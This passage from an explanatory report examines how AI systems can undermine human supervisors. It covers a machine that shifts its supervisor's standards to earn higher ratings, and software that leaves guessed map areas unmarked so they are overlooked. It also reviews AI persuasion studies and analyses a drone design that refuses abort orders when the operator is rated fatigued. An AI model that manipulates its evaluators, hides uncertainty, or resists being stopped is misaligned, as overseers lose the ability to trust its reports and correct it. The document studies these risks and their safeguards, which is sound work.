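The theories above allow for an evaluator with false beliefs but assume that the evaluator's values are fixed. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues studied the harder problem of a machine whose actions change what the person wants.

Suppose a supervisor rates ten weekly reports from a machine, at first giving 8 to a thorough report and 4 to a short summary. If the machine sends only summaries, with remarks about how much time they save, then after two weeks the supervisor starts giving 10 to a summary and would give 6 to a thorough report.

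| | Ratings the machine receives | Total by the supervisor's original standard | Total by the later standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thorough reports | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Ten summaries | 88 | 40 | 100 |

Training on total ratings favours the summaries because the machine gets higher ratings by changing the supervisor's standard and then meeting it. Whether the machine has served the supervisor depends on which standard is used to judge it. The later standard is better informed if the supervisor found by experience that they never needed the details, but there is more reason to use the original if the remarks just wore them down. Always using the original standard would protect the supervisor from pressure but would also ignore anything they learned. Carroll and colleagues compared several definitions of what the machine should aim for, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence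 or made the machine too cautious.

### Predicting, adapting and manipulating

A rule against all influence would also ban useful explanations. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The map example shows how the same knowledge of an operator could serve different purposes.

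| | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Estimates what the supervisor will believe or approve | Estimates that the operator will take a sharp map to be complete |
| Adapting | Changes its work or its presentation to suit the supervisor | Marks the guessed areas in red, because the operator would otherwise overlook them |
| Manipulating | Changes the supervisor's beliefs or wishes by deception or pressure | Leaves the guessed areas unmarked, because the operator will overlook them |

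A machine's prediction of how its supervisor will judge something has no effect on the supervisor until the machine acts on it. When the machine adapts its reports to the supervisor, it is harder to tell whether it is helping or misleading them. A shorter report may help a tired operator find the important facts, or it may leave out facts they would have questioned. One test is whether the adaptation would still work if the supervisor knew the reason for it. Marking facts in red to draw attention to them would still work, but leaving guesses unmarked so that the supervisor accepts them would not.

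### How far influence reaches

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which AI competed with people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was reliably more persuasive, and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers did. Its advantage came from producing large amounts of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A supervisor who reads a machine's account of its own work faces the same imbalance, because the machine can produce arguments faster than anyone can check them.

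Covert influence in everyday use appears to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for ordinary purposes. After four weeks to get used to it, one group received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

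| | Shift in attitude | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of opportunities. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40% of the group never had a conversation in which the policy came up. That cannot be the whole explanation, because even if the entire effect fell on the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations for them. The chatbot also argued for the policy in passing, at most once in a conversation.

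*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise contrasts the strong results of persuasion studies with a lack of evidence for such effects outside them. Tadepalli also points out that an AI able to persuade people could get them to act on its behalf.

The participants in these studies were ordinary users who changed an opinion or a donation. None was a trained supervisor deciding whether to approve a machine's work, so the figures do not transfer directly. Some differences would make a supervisor easier to influence. For example, the conversation is already about the machine's work, so the machine does not need an opening to bring it up. In a side experiment closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes in that group shifted by 0.17 standard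 deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

Other differences would protect supervisors. Training and professional duty give them reasons to look for faults, and they can often check a claim against logs or instruments, which is harder with an opinion about economic policy. An experiment with trained supervisors would have to measure how often they approve bad work, because their general attitude to the machine could change without affecting their decisions.

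### Safeguards

One safeguard is to show supervisors what the machine predicts about them. In the map example, the software could display its prediction that the operator will probably take the map to be complete, along with the fact that the software guessed a third of the area. The operator would then rate the map at 2, and the software would get a higher rating by delivering the blurred map. But this safeguard depends on accurate disclosure from a system that gains by misleading the operator. Lang and colleagues note that it would help if people could query a system about what they had not seen, but that finding out what information a system holds is an unsolved problem.

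Designers can also limit how the estimate is used. They might let it influence when the machine asks a question, how it lays out a report and how a training process interprets ratings, but forbid its use in choosing what to leave out. A stricter version would keep the model of the evaluator's beliefs in a separate program that the system under evaluation cannot read. These limits work only on a model that somebody built. If a network has learned to predict its evaluators as a by-product of training, there is no separate file to display or restrict, and developers have to test for this ability. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their measurement could give early warning, since a sudden rise during training might mean that the grader has begun to reward something the developers did not intend, but they have not yet shown that it works for this purpose.

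Judging by later outcomes deals with the incentive itself. If the operator rates the map after a search team has used it, the guessed areas are more likely to count against it. The drawback is delay, and luck also affects results, so a good map may precede a failed search. A cheaper option is to inspect a random sample thoroughly. If q is the share of maps that somebody checks against the full survey data, the average rating of the guessed map is

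9.2 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 9.2 − 7.2q

This falls below the blurred map's 7 once q exceeds about 31%. If the operator gives −20 to any map where they find unmarked guesses, checking about 8% of maps is enough. But under a heavy penalty, a system that predicts it could be misjudged may give the operator too much detail, the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe.

Later outcomes are also a weaker safeguard when the machine can change how people judge them. The supervisor who came to prefer summaries would rate a whole year of them highly. Checking for this influence requires a standard the machine has had no chance to alter, such as criteria the supervisor wrote down before the work began or the opinion of someone who has not worked with the machine. Either could be wrong when it conflicts with the supervisor's current view, but the conflict gives the supervisor a reason to ask why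 their view changed.

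## Privacy, responsibility and legal limits

A run-time operator model is also a record of a person at work. It may contain hours of heartbeat and eye-movement data, and estimates of when that person was tired, slow or confused. An employer can use it for much more than dividing up tasks, and an investigator may ask for it after an accident.

### What monitoring costs the operator

Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, considers people who supervise drone swarms in disasters. The work comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that is developing such swarms for rescue services and the military, and is exploring software that would give the drones more autonomy when the operator's body signals suggest overload. Longo reviews other people's research to identify risks, and does not estimate how common they are.

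Employers may use data collected for safety for other purposes. A manager who has a fatigue score for every shift, for example, may start to consult it when ranking, promoting or disciplining people. Asking for consent gives little protection, because employees cannot easily refuse their employer. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) cites Amazon's monitoring of warehouse workers to assess their performance as a prominent example of misuse.

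Monitoring also gives the machine more information about the operator without showing the operator how the machine works. A person who suddenly loses a task may not know which signal triggered the change or how the software interpreted it. They may come to rely on the machine too much, or be unable to step in when it is wrong. Longo wants operators to be able to see, contest and override these changes. But contesting an estimate of one's own state is awkward, because even an impaired operator might say they feel fine.

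Bainbridge warned that manual skill fades without use, and Longo extends the point to moral judgment, which people develop by dealing with difficult cases. Suppose the busiest tenth of a rescue operator's time contains 60% of the hard decisions about whom to help first. Software that takes over in those periods leaves the operator only 40% of the hard decisions to practise on. The operator may still be legally responsible for the decisions they no longer practise making.

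A standard baseline can misread neurodivergent or disabled operators. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports overload in 10% of normal minutes for 97 operators out of 100, but in 60% for the other three, whose ordinary signals resemble other people's overload. Across the whole group, the monitor would be right in 88.5% of normal minutes, so the average would hide the problem. Those three would lose tasks for most of every shift and might also fail a fitness check. A personal baseline would help, but recording one gives the employer even more intimate data.

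### Brain data in the armed forces

*AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million project by the US Air Force and the start-up Neurable to test whether headphones with EEG sensors can track service members' "cognitive fitness". The researchers will compare people's brain signals with their performance, for instance on memory tests with and without enough sleep. The device would then alert wearers to significant changes during the day. Another company, Aptima, is developing a helmet system to monitor helicopter pilots' cognitive states, according to Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*.

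Sternstein's article, which Marine Corps Times also carried, includes warnings of misuse from several scientists and lawyers. EEG data can reveal epilepsy and mild cognitive impairment, and superiors might discriminate against someone whose brain does not reach the desired state. Neurable says it discards data it does not need and encrypts the rest, and the Air Force laboratory removes names during experiments. Jared Genser of the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, expects that better AI will eventually trace such data back to individuals. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the National Defense University, argues in a personal capacity that service members must be able to opt out without penalty.

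These are warnings about what could happen, and the article reports no misuse of the Air Force data. Consumer devices provide a more concrete example. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that tens of millions of hours of recordings were used without explicit consent.

Governments may also be tempted to infer more than fatigue. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) cites critics who argue that using AI to read minds from voices or faces has no scientific backing and will compound errors. A United Nations report summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends treating brain data as a protected national security asset. That might keep the data from a foreign power, but it would not by itself stop a soldier's own commander from misusing it.

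### The case for monitoring

NHTSA attributes several hundred road deaths a year in the United States to drowsy drivers, and police probably miss others because they have no roadside test for tiredness.

People are also poor judges of their own impairment. In a 2003 experiment, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited people to four or six hours in bed a night for two weeks. Their performance fell as far as it does after one or two nights without sleep, but they rated themselves as only slightly sleepy. Asking operators whether they are fit to continue will therefore miss some of those who most need relief.

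Automation adds to the problem. Pfister cites data showing that owners of partly automated cars paid less attention to the road as soon as they switched the automation on.

The usual alternative to measuring fatigue is a fixed limit on working hours, which takes alert people off duty and leaves others working after poor sleep. A fatigue record can also help workers, for example by showing that an employer scheduled too many tasks in a row. But the estimates are often wrong for new people and new tasks, so these are better reasons for warning an operator or arranging relief than for taking away the operator's authority.

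### Who answers for a wrong estimate

Longo argues that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority, and cites work by Sterz and others, who hold that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The table applies this approach to four accidents.

| What happened | Who should answer |
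|---|---|
| The machine wrongly rated the operator unfit, took over and made a mistake | Those who tested the monitor, set its threshold and let it take control |
| The machine rightly rated the operator unfit, and the operator overruled it | Whoever made an impaired person the only check, and the operator if they refused available relief |
| The machine rightly rated the operator unfit, and a commander ordered them to continue | The commander |
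| The machine wrongly rated the operator fit, and nobody stepped in | Those who relied on the monitor, and the operator if they knew they were exhausted |

Overruling the machine is not negligent in itself. With the workload monitor described earlier, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be correct about two-thirds of the time. If managers punish operators only when an accident follows a dismissed alarm, operators will learn to comply with every alarm.

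In practice, people may assign blame differently from the table. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several well-known accidents and their media coverage, and argued that people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

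Memex's blog post *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber could review its drivers' conduct from recordings but rarely did. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. This is a mixed case, because the driver had some control and neglected it, but the company had a way to discover such inattention beforehand.

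### An overload estimate in the accident log

Suppose a drone crashes, and the log shows that the software rated its operator as overloaded some time in the previous ten minutes. This looks damning, but the same monitor wrongly flags 10% of normal minutes. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in ten entirely normal minutes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

An investigator who looks back far enough will nearly always find a flag, and would be almost certain to find one for an operator with an unusual baseline.

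A flag in the exact minute of the crash is better evidence. In general, 32% of these flags are correct. If a crash is five times as likely in an overloaded minute as in a normal one, the chance that this flag is correct rises to 70%. If overload doesn't affect crashes, the chance stays at 32%. The flag's value as evidence therefore depends on how much overload contributes to crashes, which may be what the investigator is trying to find out.

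Even a correct estimate does not show that the operator was at fault. Longo adopts a distinction between people who were overloaded or lacked the competence, people who knowingly broke a rule, and people who reasonably disagreed with the rule. Overload normally counts as an excuse. It also raises the question of whether the employer was responsible, because its software had calculated that the operator was struggling while they were still in charge. If the display hid the estimate from the operator, as Vogl and colleagues recommend during demanding work, the operator had less warning than the employer.

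A fair log would therefore record what the operator could see, what choices they had and whether anyone else received the alarm. Longo makes a similar recommendation for triage, where a log may show that an operator approved a casualty's category but not how uncertain that category was.

### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

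These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency triage and safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Manufacturers can generally keep selling a model that was on the market before its date, as long as they do not significantly change the design.

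Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to machinery or civil aviation products. The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, and take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. A swarm could therefore fall under Article 14 when a rescue service uses it for triage, while an army's version would be exempt.

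An operator monitor may itself be high-risk, because the list of sensitive uses includes AI that allocates tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or traits, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. Software that reassigns an operator's tasks according to their eye movements arguably does this. If the monitor is high-risk, someone must be able to disregard its output, and that person can hardly be the operator it has just rated unfit.

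### Fatigue, emotion and intention

The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which here includes heartbeats, brain signals, eye movements and typing rhythm. It makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. The table shows how the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, treat some cases.

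| What the system infers | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A pilot's or driver's fatigue, to prevent accidents | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Employees' general stress levels, boredom or burnout | Banned |
| Stress or poor concentration in someone using dangerous machines | Allowed if it poses a specific danger, but the employer may not use the data to assess performance |
| Anger in call-centre staff | Banned, except for personal training that has no effect on their employment |

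The safety exception is narrow. An employer has to show an explicit need and consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor, which needs no body sensors, suggests that such methods sometimes work.

The guidelines do not say how to treat workload. Workload is not obviously an emotion, but signals such as skin conductance cannot distinguish it from one. A developer could therefore label an output "workload" when the signal partly reflects anxiety. The Commission warns against avoiding the ban by relabelling emotions as attitudes, and a regulator might apply the same reasoning to workload.

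The legal status of intent inference is also uncertain. The Act's ban mentions only emotions, but its definition of an emotion recognition system also covers intentions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both, while Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* describes the point as unclear. Software that infers a pilot's plan from gaze might therefore need the safety exception. Inferring the plan from the commands the pilot selects is probably legally safer, because the Commission's guidelines exclude the content of written text but include the way a person types.

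### Health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to recordings of operators as well as the inferences drawn from them. Heart or brain recordings that reveal something about a person's health are health data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Explicit consent is one, but regulators seldom accept that an employee's consent is freely given. Another ground covers assessing an employee's capacity to work, but the processing must be under the responsibility of someone bound by professional secrecy, a condition that an occupational doctor can meet more easily than a shift manager.

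The GDPR also requires a specific purpose for collecting data and forbids later use for an incompatible one. This is the main legal barrier to using fatigue-monitoring data in performance reviews. Regulators had acted on related concerns before the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position.

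Privacy rules can make it harder to check a monitor for fairness. A developer who wants to know whether the monitor misreads people with a certain disability needs data about disability, which is health data. The Digital Omnibus allows developers and users of AI systems to process such data to find and correct bias, if no other data would do. They must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards.

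The United States has no equivalent general law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover most makers of apps and wearable devices. According to Sternstein's article on military neurotechnology, only California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana protect brain data in their consumer privacy laws.

### Human judgment over force

The US Defense Department set its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The 2023 text required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

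The word "appropriate" leaves the level of human judgment open. The directive did not require a person to approve each attack. It allowed weapons that select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them, though in most cases senior officials had to review the weapon first. A commander could exercise judgment in advance by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. The directive set no level of fatigue at which an operator's judgment stops being adequate.

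Longo interprets appropriate human judgment to mean that only people may make certain kinds of decision. In military surveillance, these include what to collect, which categories count as relevant to targeting and how to treat uncertainty. On that reading, a machine could take over navigation from a tired operator but not decide whether a vehicle is a target.

### Authority that shrinks with a fatigue score

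Suppose a drone's software takes over route planning when the operator's fatigue score is moderate, and stops accepting orders to abort when the score is high. Taking over route planning is compatible with human oversight, which does not require a person to direct every movement. Refusing orders to abort is incompatible with oversight, even temporarily, because under Article 14, an overseer should be able to reverse the system's output and stop it, and an operator who can do neither can only watch.

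An exhausted operator may oversee badly, since fatigue weakens self-control and the grasp of information, two of the conditions that Longo cites. Withdrawing the operator's authority leaves them meeting fewer of these conditions, because it also removes their power to affect the outcome.

A defender of the design could reply that the commander who approved the threshold exercised human judgment. The argument has some force under the US directive, provided the commander understood how often the score is wrong. It is weaker under Article 14, which requires effective oversight while the system is in use.

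If the operator lost authority at every alarm from the monitor described earlier, they would be without it for more than an hour of an eight-hour shift, mostly when they were not overloaded. Unless somebody else could step in, nobody would be overseeing the drone during that time.

A fatigue score can trigger a call for a relief operator. Until that person has taken over with full authority, the first operator can still stop the machine, and the machine starts no new task that needs supervision. This requires spare staff, and organisations often adopt automation to avoid employing them.
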